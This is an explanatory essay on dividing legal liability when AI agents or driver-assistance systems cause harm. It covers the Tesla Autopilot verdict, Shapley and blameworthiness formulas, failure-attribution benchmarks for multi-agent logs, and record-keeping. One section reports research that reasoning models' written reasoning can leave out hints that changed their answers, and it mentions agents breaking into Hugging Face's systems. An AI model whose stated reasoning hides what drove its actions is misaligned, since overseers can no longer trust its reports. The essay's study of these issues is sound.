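On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the driver-assistance system Autopilot engaged, when he dropped his phone and looked for it on the floor. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

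Both sides agreed that McGee had been careless. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that the plaintiffs accused Tesla of letting drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and of doing too little to keep them attentive. They also argued that the name Autopilot misled people about what the system could do.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Hanson Bridgett (2025) gives the damages before this division as $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. These are the resulting shares:

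| Victim | Total damages | McGee's 67% | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $39.53 million | $19.47 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $46.90 million | $23.10 million |
| Total | $129 million | $86.43 million | $42.57 million |

Florida uses proportionate liability for most negligence and product claims, so Tesla did not have to cover McGee's share. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant at the trial. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which brought its total to about $243 million. Punitive damages are meant to punish a defendant and don't depend on its share of the loss in the way compensatory damages do.

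If McGee had been the one injured, he would have recovered nothing in most states under the same percentages, as Marquette Law School points out. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. A finding that Tesla was one-third at fault may therefore bring a Tesla owner no compensation, even though it would be worth a lot to an injured bystander.

In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. It also said that no car on the market in 2019 could have prevented the crash. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's request to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it.

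Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Business groups support Tesla, warning in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that the verdict will discourage manufacturers from adding safety features. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

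The jury's percentages also affect the argument over punitive damages. Tesla says that any limit should be calculated from the compensatory damages it owes. A limit of three times that amount, $42.57 million, would be about $128 million and would cut the punitive award by more than a third. A limit of three times the full $129 million would be $387 million, which would leave the award unchanged.

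The jury did not have to explain why it chose 67% rather than 60% or 80%. Computer scientists have proposed several ways to calculate responsibility more systematically.

### The degree of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern begin by observing that causation is all or nothing, although people often think that some causes matter more than others. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, every voter helped cause the victory, but each seems less responsible than if the result had been 6–5.

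They define the degree of responsibility as

1 / (k + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the contribution became decisive. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so *k* is 0 and each voter's degree is 1. In an 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides before one more switch could change the result. The degree is then 1/6. Anything that did not cause the outcome has a degree of 0.

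In the cold-storage example, the loss requires X's request and at least one of the two cancellations. All three happened.

- X is already decisive, because the goods would have been safe without its request. Its degree is 1/(0 + 1) = 1.
- Y becomes decisive if Z does not cancel, which is one change. Its degree is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.
- Z becomes decisive if Y does not cancel, so its degree is also 1/2.

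These figures add up to 2 (the degrees in the 6–5 election add up to 6), so they are not shares of the loss. If a court multiplied each figure by $90,000, it would collect $180,000. Dividing each figure by the total would give X half and the carriers a quarter each, but nothing in the definition justifies that step.

The measure does answer the carriers' excuse well. Each carrier argues that its own cancellation made no difference because the other carrier also cancelled. But the other's cancellation only lowers each carrier's degree of responsibility from 1 to 1/2, not to 0.

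The timing of the cancellations can also matter. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 and Billy's is 0. If the staff had moved the pallets as soon as Y cancelled, and Z had cancelled afterwards, Y would be like Suzy and Z like Billy.

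If two children throw rocks at a bottle, a model that records only who threw a rock counts both children as causes. To distinguish between them, the model must also record whose rock hit the bottle. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that two people can agree on the definition of a cause and still disagree about which model fits the facts. He considers this an advantage because it focuses the argument on how the world works, which is also what lawyers usually argue about.

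### The Shapley value

The contributors' shares must add up to the whole loss. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a method for dividing what a group produces together. To apply it to a loss, we suppose that the parties join one at a time and record how much the loss grows when each one joins. A party's Shapley value is the average of these increases over every possible order of joining.

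In symbols, if v(S) is the loss that a set of parties S would cause without the others, party *i* out of *n* parties receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain *i*, and |S| is the number of parties in it. With three parties there are only six orders, so it is easier to list them:

| Order of joining | Party that completes the harm |
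|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | Y |
| X, Z, Y | Z |
| Y, X, Z | X |
| Y, Z, X | X |
| Z, X, Y | X |
| Z, Y, X | X |

X completes the harm in four of the six orders, and Y and Z each complete it in one. Their shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so the wholesaler (X) would pay $60,000 and the carriers (Y and Z) would pay $15,000 each.

The method's advantages are that the shares always add up to the whole loss, two parties with the same effect pay the same, and a party that never makes a difference pays nothing. But the result depends heavily on how the court counts the parties. If one company ran both Y and Z, there would be only two parties, each necessary for the loss, and the wholesaler and the carrier would pay $45,000 each. As separate companies, the two carriers pay $30,000 between them for the same conduct.

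### What both measures leave out

Neither calculation accounts for what the parties knew, what it would have cost them to prevent the loss, or whether they had a duty to do so. Y's carrier and Z's carrier bear equal shares, although Z's carrier knew that it had not collected the goods. The wholesaler pays the most, although its carelessness is the most debatable of the three.

The formula does not consider whether a party breached a duty, which becomes a serious problem when the court adds more parties. X would not have sent its request without the language model it runs on, so the model's developer was also necessary for the loss. With four parties, the Shapley values are 5/12 each for the wholesaler and the developer and 1/12 for each carrier. The developer would pay $37,500 even though it did nothing wrong. The same reasoning could include the electricity company. A court would have to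 decide who breached a duty before using the formula, and include only those parties.

Chockler and Halpern partly account for what people know through a separate measure, the degree of blame. It is the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected before acting, averaged over the situations they thought possible. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and nobody knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

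Suppose Y's carrier should have thought there was a 50% chance that the goods were still in the store and, if they were, a 50% chance that Z would cancel too. If the goods were there, Y's degree of responsibility would be 1/2 if Z cancelled and 1 if Z did not, for an average of 0.75. Halving this for the chance that the goods were not there gives a degree of blame of 0.375. If the carrier had good reason to think there was only a 10% chance that the goods were there, the degree of blame would be 0.075.

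Halpern notes that legal arguments may depend on what a person should have known rather than what they did know, and the calculation can use either. Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately left out intentions and the other actions a person could have taken, both of which seem necessary for moral judgements.

### Adding costs and groups

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner added those alternatives in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). They compare what a person did with each thing the person could have done instead. In simplified form, the blameworthiness of an action relative to a more expensive alternative is

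δ × (N − c) / N

Here δ is how much less likely the person believed the harm would have been under the alternative, and *c* is the alternative's extra cost. The larger *N* is, the less that cost excuses the person, and a large enough *N* makes it almost irrelevant. The person's overall blameworthiness is the highest score across the alternatives.

Under the same beliefs as before, Y's carrier could instead phone the store and refuse to cancel if the goods are there. Calling would reduce the chance of harm from 50% to 25%, so δ is 0.25. The remaining risk is that Z cancels anyway. If the call costs $5 and *N* is $1,000, the carrier's blameworthiness is 0.25 × 0.995, or about 0.249. If the only way to check were to send an inspector for $500, it would be 0.125.

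Learned Hand's test only separates careful conduct from careless conduct, whereas Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure degrees of blameworthiness. Their measure doesn't require the harm to happen, so a carrier who avoids causing harm by luck can be as blameworthy as one who causes it. A court would still have to establish causation separately.

The measure can fail to assign blame when there are several parties. If Y's carrier was certain that Z would cancel, calling the store would not have reduced the chance of harm, so δ is 0. If Z's carrier was equally certain that Y would cancel, neither carrier is blameworthy at all, and the carriers' earlier excuse works again, this time based on their beliefs.

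In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), Meir Friedenberg and Halpern first assess how much each possible group could have reduced the chance of harm by acting together, and how great a burden that would have been. They then use the Shapley value to divide the blame among the individuals. Neither carrier could have saved the food alone, but together they could have, so they share the blame as a pair.

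With X included, the wholesaler could have prevented the loss alone by not making the request. If prevention takes no effort and everyone knows the facts, the shares are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. If coordinating would have taken the two carriers so much effort that their blameworthiness as a pair falls to one half, the wholesaler's share rises to 5/6 and each carrier's falls to 1/12. That makes sense if coordination really was difficult. In the example, however, each carrier could have told the other about a full slot in one message, so the reduction in their blameworthiness should be close to zero.

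### Blame over a series of decisions

Agents usually make many decisions in a row, and each decision changes what the other agents do next. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021), Stelios Triantafyllou, Adish Singla and Goran Radanovic looked for fair ways to divide the value lost when agents with a shared goal do worse than they could have.

They found that the Shapley value can fail to reward an agent for improving. In an invented example, a packing agent is always late. A delivery agent can use a fast schedule, which loses $10,000 if packing is late and nothing if it is on time, or a slow schedule, which loses $6,000 either way.

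With the fast schedule, the delivery agent alone could have saved $4,000 by switching to the slow one, and the packing agent alone could have saved all $10,000 by being on time. The Shapley method assigns $2,000 of the loss to the delivery agent and $8,000 to the packing agent. If the delivery agent switches to the slow schedule, the loss falls to $6,000. Neither agent could then save anything by changing alone, so the method assigns $3,000 to each. The delivery agent's share rises from $2,000 to $3,000 even though it reduced the loss by adapting sensibly to an unreliable partner.

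Triantafyllou and colleagues also examined the Banzhaf index, which averages a party's effect over all possible groups of the others and ignores the order in which they join. The index can assign more blame than there is loss. In the cold-storage example, it assigns 3/4 of the loss to X and 1/4 to each carrier, so the three firms would pay a total of $112,500 for $90,000 of food. The researchers' own method avoids both problems, but it can leave part of the loss unassigned. That may be acceptable for engineers who want to improve a system, but a court would still have to decide who pays the remainder.

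### Whether a court could use the formulas

A judge could consider a Shapley calculation as expert evidence but could not let it settle the division, because the 1978 Act requires the division to be just and equitable. The American *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* lists the strength of the causal connection as only one factor, alongside the nature of the risky conduct, any awareness of the risk and any intent to do harm. The simpler formulas measure something like the causal factor and leave out the others.

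The plaintiffs in *Benavides* argued that the crash required both an inattentive driver and a system that let him be inattentive. If so, the driver and Tesla would each have a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/2. The jury instead assigned 67% to the driver, McGee, and 33% to Tesla, presumably because it thought McGee had behaved worse. Tesla argued that a better design would have made no difference, in which case both measures would give it 0. The formulas can't settle whether a better design would have prevented the crash, because they need that answer as an input.

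Blameworthiness measures include more of what courts care about, but someone has to supply the probabilities and choose *N*. No market price or statute sets how much inconvenience should excuse a careless carrier. Calculations over a series of decisions also require evidence of what each agent would have done if the others had behaved differently, and that evidence is often missing. A figure such as 0.249 could seem more precise to a jury than it is when its main inputs are guesses.

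In the cold-storage example, a court should therefore assign something like 40% of the loss to Z's carrier, 35% to the wholesaler and 25% to Y's carrier, rather than use the Shapley shares. The Shapley formula puts two-thirds of the loss on the wholesaler because its agent's request was necessary, while either carrier's cancellation would have been enough without the other. This reduces each carrier's share because the other carrier was also careless, which is a poor reason to reduce it.

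The formulas are more promising in contracts. Before joining a shared marketplace that connects their agents, firms could agree on who counts as a party, which events the causal model includes and how to divide a loss among those at fault. They could adjust the rule if it produced strange results. The agreement would not bind the rival, but it could save the three firms a second lawsuit over who reimburses whom.

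## Finding out which agent or person caused the harm

A court can't divide a loss until it knows what each party did. The cold-storage example gives those facts, but at first the rival would have only a spoiled consignment and perhaps the store's record that two carriers had cancelled the booking. That record would look the same whether a manager lied, a program dropped a zero or three agents misread one another.

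### What an investigator has to reconstruct

| Question | Evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised what? | Orders given to X, and the permissions each firm gave its agent | The wholesaler and the carriers |
| Which agent acted? | Records that link each cancellation to Y or Z | The store and the carriers |
| What messages passed? | Each message as the sender sent it and as the recipient received it | All three firms and the maker of the booking software |
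| Would a different act have prevented the loss? | A test of what the agents would have done instead | Nobody, until someone runs the test |

Good records can establish who gave the orders, which agents acted and what they sent each other, but not whether a different act would have saved the food, because records only cover what happened. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly warns software teams that one complete log may support several causal explanations.

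### The Who&When experiments

Reading these logs is slow, so researchers have tested whether a language model can do it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a collection of 184 logs of failed tasks. Of these, 126 came from agent teams that an algorithm had assembled, each for a single question, and had at most 10 steps. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand, and had up to 130 steps.

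The researchers defined a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a log contained several, they chose the earliest. Three experts divided the logs among themselves and, for each one, named the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until all three agreed. Each expert then checked another's work. The labelling took about 84 hours in total.

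The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the same agents and steps in three ways. These are the average results:

| Method | What the model reads | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | The whole log | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | One more step at a time, until it reports a mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | Whichever half it thinks contains the mistake, repeatedly | 40.5% | 13.6% |
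| Random guess | Nothing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

None of the three methods was best at finding both the agent and the decisive step. Reading the whole log worked best for finding the agent but was worse than guessing for finding the step. On the longest logs, all three methods found almost no decisive steps.

The methods were more useful when the researchers pooled many failures. All three methods correctly identified the Magentic-One agent that caused the most failures. This would help a developer decide what to fix, but a court has to decide what happened in one accident.

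### Higher scores and disputed labels

Scores have risen considerably since then. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) map which steps used information from earlier ones and trace the failure backwards. They then use a model to assess whether correcting each suspect step would have made the task succeed. Their method found the right agent in 74% of the long logs and the right step in 33%. In the short logs, it found the right agent in 67% and the right step in 50%.

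Newer models do about as well without a special method. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of long logs and the right step in 36%. The test set may have been small, since these percentages are consistent with only 28 logs.

These scores measure agreement with human labels, and human labelers often disagree. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step that helped cause a failure in 289 logs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16% were marked by all three, and 56% were marked by just one. Some disagreements were about how the agents should have approached the task. One expert might expect them to search the web first, while another might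 accept starting with code. Expert witnesses would probably disagree in the same way about what a careful agent would have done.

Researchers also define the responsible step differently. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) blame a later agent, rather than the earliest mistake, if that agent had the job of catching the mistake and missed it. In the interaction version of the cold-storage example, Zhang and colleagues' definition would probably select X's request, because it was the earliest mistake and correcting it would have saved the food. Chen and colleagues' definition would probably select the first carrier to cancel without a proper check. The two definitions would then select different companies, whereas a court can hold all of them liable.

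High scores can also come from shortcuts. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on the data tested. In the paper's own collection of 596 failures, replaying the run confirmed a decisive step in only 66. In most of the others, the agent had stopped early when it could still have finished the task.

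Another dataset, Who&When Pro, contains errors that researchers inserted. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) calls attribution on the dataset's single-agent logs "nearly saturated". But Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that in one group of these logs the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the inserted error. Models trained on that group found the error at least 99.7% of the time, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps.

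### Replaying the failure

A more direct test is to restore the system to an earlier moment, change one action and run it again to see whether the harm still occurs, which applies the legal but-for test as an experiment.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests whether replacing one of an agent's actions would turn a failed run into a success. It uses 62 failures from a simulated retailer's back office, where agents issued refunds and adjusted stock. A second model read the failed run and proposed one replacement action, and the original agent then continued from there five times. The researchers also restarted the agent with its original action, to check whether it would have recovered anyway. The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51 percentage points, but five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

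A successful repair doesn't show that the original action was careless. The second model knew the run had failed and could see everything that followed, but a court asks what a careful party would have done with the information available at the time. The repair may also come long after the original mistake, as when a store employee notices the error and puts the pallets back.

Replays can also differ from the original run without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated system whose tools sometimes failed at random. Five restored copies of each state always behaved the same way as each other, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files left out the program's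 position in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed the differences.

An investigator should therefore check that an unaltered replay reproduces the accident before changing anything. That may be impossible when another company hosts the model the agents run on, because the model may not give repeatable answers or the company may have withdrawn the version involved. Replaying the cold-storage loss would also require three firms to cooperate when each hopes to blame the others.

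### Accuracy and the standard of proof

In most civil cases in England and America, the claimant must show that their account is more likely than not to be true. A method that names the right agent 74% or 82% of the time does not necessarily meet that standard, because an average score is not the probability that the method is right about a particular accident. For example, if one agent causes 70% of the failures in a test set, a program that always names that agent will score 70% without reading any logs, but its answer is no evidence of who caused a particular loss.

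Courts are wary of statistical evidence even when the numbers are sound. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. A spectator chosen at random probably got in without paying, but few people think the organisers should win a lawsuit against that spectator on that probability alone.

The tests also require a model to name exactly one agent, so it can't answer that two firms were careless or that none was. A negligence claimant must identify not only the agent but also what the agent's deployer or maker did wrong. That usually means finding the faulty step, and even the best methods get the step wrong about half the time on short logs and more often on long ones.

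Models used to diagnose failures may also systematically attribute them to the wrong kind of company. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined 102 failures. Human reviewers traced 56 of them to the software that carries a model's commands to its tools, but a model given the logs attributed 97 to the language model. In a lawsuit, that mistake could shift a claim from a tooling provider to a model developer.

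Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), American federal judges can consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence. Models' current error rates are a good reason to exclude a model's verdict when nothing else supports it, and they are far too high for a criminal conviction. An expert could still use a model to find suspicious passages and then check them against the records.

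Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*, describe a more cautious method, which identifies a stretch of the log instead of a single step. The user chooses how often that stretch should contain the decisive error, say 90% of the time. This helps if one firm's agent took every step in the stretch. But the chosen rate is guaranteed only on average, across cases similar to those the researchers used to calibrate the method, and a disputed accident between strangers' agents may not resemble them.

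### Logs and identifiers

Fuller records also make the faulty step easier to find. Who&When recorded what the agents wrote but not what they read. When Chen and colleagues gave a model full logs of 220 failures, including each agent's inputs and the system's set-up, it found the faulty step 30% of the time, compared with 17% without the inputs and set-up. In the cold-storage example, a log of outputs would show that Y cancelled, but investigators would need Y's inputs to see which messages it had counted as confirmation.

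Srinivasan wants the law to require handover logs in which each entry records which agent acted, who built it, its instructions and its output. Common formats already exist, including one for agents' actions and tool calls from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software.

Logs can be wrong, however. More than 900 British sub-postmasters were convicted in cases that often relied on records from Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting software. A company could also alter its own log after an accident. Engineers can make alterations detectable by including in each entry a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that an altered entry no longer matches its fingerprint. This can't detect an entry that was false from the start. Comparing the sender's log with the recipient's is a better check for false entries, and would quickly reveal a dropped zero.

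An identifier links an agent to a company that can be held responsible for it, much as a number plate links a car to its registered keeper. America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Srinivasan reports that the initiative treats agents' identity and authentication as a research priority, and that a NIST concept paper considers how to adapt existing identity standards to systems of several agents.

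In September, congressmen Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would give NIST a year to write standards for deploying agents securely. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, the standards would cover tamper-proof logs, and organisations would keep a continuous inventory of their agents. Gottheimer said the bill would help companies know "exactly who's behind" the agents on their networks. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them.

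Identifiers work best between agents that deal with each other openly. The rival's lawyers would have learned from them which firms ran Y and Z. Hugging Face spent days not knowing whose agents had broken in, but identifiers would have helped it less, because an intruder doesn't have to show one. To establish who gave the order, an investigator also needs the deployer's own records of users and permissions.

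### An agent's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can look like a confession. If X had written "the slot is full, but the manager wants it cleared", the rival's lawyers would want to see it.

A model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced the model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are now old, but the experiment shows that a plausible explanation can omit the deciding factor.

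Zheng and colleagues found a related gap between what small models write and the information inside them. A simple classifier that read one model's internal activity located the faulty step in 48% of short logs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time.

Reasoning that the agent wrote before acting is still better evidence than an explanation it writes afterwards. The earlier text can affect what the agent does, as the pricing experiments showed, and an investigator can test whether it did by changing the text and replaying the run. If someone asks the agent a week later why it cancelled, it writes a new text, possibly without access to the old one. Courts should give that answer very little weight unless other records support it.

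### Preservation, privacy and secrecy

Companies routinely delete logs, so victims' lawyers often begin by sending a letter demanding that the company keep them. In American federal courts, a party must take reasonable steps to keep relevant evidence once it should expect a lawsuit, and the letter makes it hard for a company to deny that it expected one. After an accident involving AI agents, the letter should cover the agents' standing instructions, permissions, model version and saved state as well as their messages. But a victim can't write to companies it has never heard of, which is another reason for agents to carry identifiers.

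Repairs can also destroy evidence. A developer that updates a dangerous agent soon after an accident may prevent further harm but make the accident impossible to replay. After a serious incident involving a high-risk system, the EU's AI Act requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. Saving a copy before the repair would usually let the developer prevent further harm and preserve the evidence.

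The main objection to keeping full logs is privacy. A full log from Alice's assistant would contain her card details, along with messages from people who never agreed to be recorded. A large store of such logs would attract thieves. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because news publishers suing it over copyright wanted them as evidence. OpenAI objected that this overrode the wishes of users who had deleted their conversations. The duty to keep new logs ended that September.

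Cost is a weaker objection to brief records. A million handovers a day at 10 kilobytes each would produce about 10 gigabytes of data, which is cheap to store. Full inputs can take far more space because an agent may reread the whole conversation at every step. There is also the cost of expert time. The experts in the study by In and colleagues each needed about half an hour for a log of 33 steps, which is worth paying for in a $90,000 dispute but not in one over a place on a gym's waiting list.

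Logs can also contain trade secrets, such as the instructions that make a product work well. This is a concern in the cold-storage example because the wholesaler would be giving its records to a competitor. Courts already deal with this problem by letting only outside lawyers and experts see sensitive documents. The need for secrecy therefore doesn't justify failing to keep a log, though it does justify limiting who can read it.

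A sensible rule for keeping records would depend on what the agent can do. Firms could keep a brief record of every handover that affects an outsider, keep the full contents for a few months when the action is hard to undo, and stop deleting records after an accident. An agent that only drafts its owner's emails wouldn't need the same record-keeping.

### When the records are missing

Courts have long drawn conclusions against people who withhold evidence. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, which kept its stones. The court told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

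Modern American rules are more lenient about lost electronic records. A federal court can tell jurors to presume that lost records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them intended to deprive its opponent of them. If the party was careless, the court can take only milder steps to repair the harm to the other side's case. A company that deletes its logs every 30 days, before anyone complains, will usually face neither measure.

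Sometimes the records never existed. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), an employer had failed to measure the noise that its worker said had damaged his hearing. The English Court of Appeal held that a judge should therefore view the worker's evidence generously. Yao would go further and make forensic logging part of an agent developer's duty of care. Failing to keep a log would then breach that duty, but the victim would still have to connect the developer to the injury, because the missing log did not cause it. The European presumptions described earlier help with that connection, but only in the claims they cover.

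A court can also infer carelessness from the accident itself, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel fell from the window of a flour dealer's warehouse onto a passer-by, who could not explain how it happened. The court thought barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses unless someone is careless, and left the dealer to show otherwise. The inference generally requires that the accident is of a kind careful people usually avoid, and that the defendant controlled whatever caused it.

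If one firm controls all the agents, the victim may not need to know which of them failed. The inference of negligence is much harder to draw when several firms are involved. The best precedent for victims is *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), in which a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. California's Supreme Court let him rely on the inference against the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him, although he couldn't say which of them had hurt him, because he had been unconscious and they were in a position to explain. Courts have been reluctant to extend this rule to defendants who were not working together, and carriers whose agents merely exchanged messages would argue that they were not.

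English law has a closer parallel in *Baker v Market Harborough* (1953). Two vehicles collided near the middle of a road at night and both drivers died, leaving no evidence of who was at fault. The Court of Appeal inferred that both had been careless and held them equally to blame. That inference was fair because both drivers were plainly involved and each should have kept to his own side.

Even if every message has disappeared, the store's record shows that each of the two carriers cancelled a booking that covered someone else's goods. That doesn't normally happen when carriers check properly, so a court could reasonably infer that both were careless unless they offered another explanation. In the error version, they could produce the receipts for booking 417 to show that the fault was in the software.

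The inference wouldn't apply to the wholesaler, because the store has no record of X and, without the messages, the rival might never learn that X had asked for the slot. It also wouldn't apply to the firms that built the agents, because even a carefully built agent sometimes makes mistakes. Missing records therefore give the most help to the parties furthest from the visible act, which is a good reason not to leave logging to their discretion.

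## Whether every harm has someone to blame

Even with complete records of what each agent and each firm did, there might be nobody who deserves blame. Philosophers have debated since 2004 whether AI makes such cases more common. They are debating moral blame, not compensation, which a court can sometimes order without finding anyone at fault.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave the original argument, which runs roughly as follows:

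1. A person deserves blame for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about how it would behave.
2. Nobody has enough control over, or knowledge of, a machine that keeps learning while in use.
3. The machine cannot deserve blame.
4. Therefore nobody deserves blame for some of the harm that such machines cause.

In Matthias's view, ordinary machines do not create this problem, because an operating manual transfers control from the maker to the operator. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns the house down is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

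Learning machines upset this arrangement because their manufacturers can't predict everything they will do. Matthias imagines a lift system in an office tower that learns by trial and error how people move around the building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which causes a financial loss. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will improve in the long run, but it can't predict that particular wait. It also can't remove all such errors, because the system learns by making them. In a more serious example, a robot pet learns to gallop because galloping saves battery power, and it runs into a child.

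Many of today's AI agents don't fit this description exactly, because their models finish training before release. But developers still have to find out what a model will do mostly by testing it, and Matthias said the same of neural networks in 2004.

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies the argument to weapons and defends the claim that machines can't deserve blame, which Matthias had mostly assumed. Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The bombing isn't a targeting error, and the AI may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI does it.

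He considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine could be responsible. The programmers may not be, because they may have warned the military that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and because a machine that makes its own choices can make ones they neither predicted nor wanted. The officer would be responsible if the weapon were merely inaccurate, as an officer who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land off target. But the more the weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its choices. And nobody can punish the machine, because an offender can only be punished if it can suffer in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent.

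Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make real decisions that their commanders don't control but are too young to answer for them. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because in a just war somebody must be able to answer for each death. His argument concerns future machines, since he thought the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still close enough to artillery for the usual rules of responsibility to apply.

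### Blame for running a risk

The claim that blame requires control leaves open what a person must have controlled. A drunk driver who passes out at the wheel has no control over the car when it hits someone, but most people blame the driver for choosing to drink and drive. A person who releases an unpredictable machine can likewise deserve blame for deciding to take the risk.

Suppose a commander knows that a drone mistakes surrendering soldiers for fighters once in every 1,000 engagements, and she uses it in 500. The chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. She can't know which engagement will go wrong, but that hardly excuses her decision to take the risk.

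Matthias anticipated this reply, writing that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts performing close to their best, doesn't guarantee that a machine will make no errors, so it doesn't settle who is responsible. But people often deserve blame for risks they understood only as percentages. A surgeon who knows that her equipment fails one time in ten and operates anyway isn't excused because she didn't know which patient it would fail.

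People can be blamed for harm from the risks they take only if taking those risks was reckless or careless. If a hospital adopts a diagnostic system that is more accurate than its doctors, and the system misses a tumour that a doctor would have found, the hospital took a sensible risk and may have done nothing wrong. Good decisions can therefore still lead to harm for which no one is to blame.

Some harm that nobody is to blame for is simply bad luck. *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) defines a responsibility gap in a way that excludes such cases. A gap exists when a "merely minimal agent", which can decide and act but can't be morally responsible, does something for which nobody is responsible, although a human who did the same thing would be. A landslide that kills a family doesn't meet this definition because it can't decide anything. A drone that shoots surrendering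 soldiers could meet it, even if the commander had good reasons to use the drone.

### Control through command

Himmelreich accepts that responsibility requires control but denies that commanders lack it. He defines a commander as controlling an outcome if it would happen in every relevantly similar situation in which she gave a certain order, and in none in which she didn't. Suppose she orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. She doesn't control whether it bombs a particular lorry, because it might have attacked another target or none, but she does control whether there is a drone over the region that may bomb something. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome.

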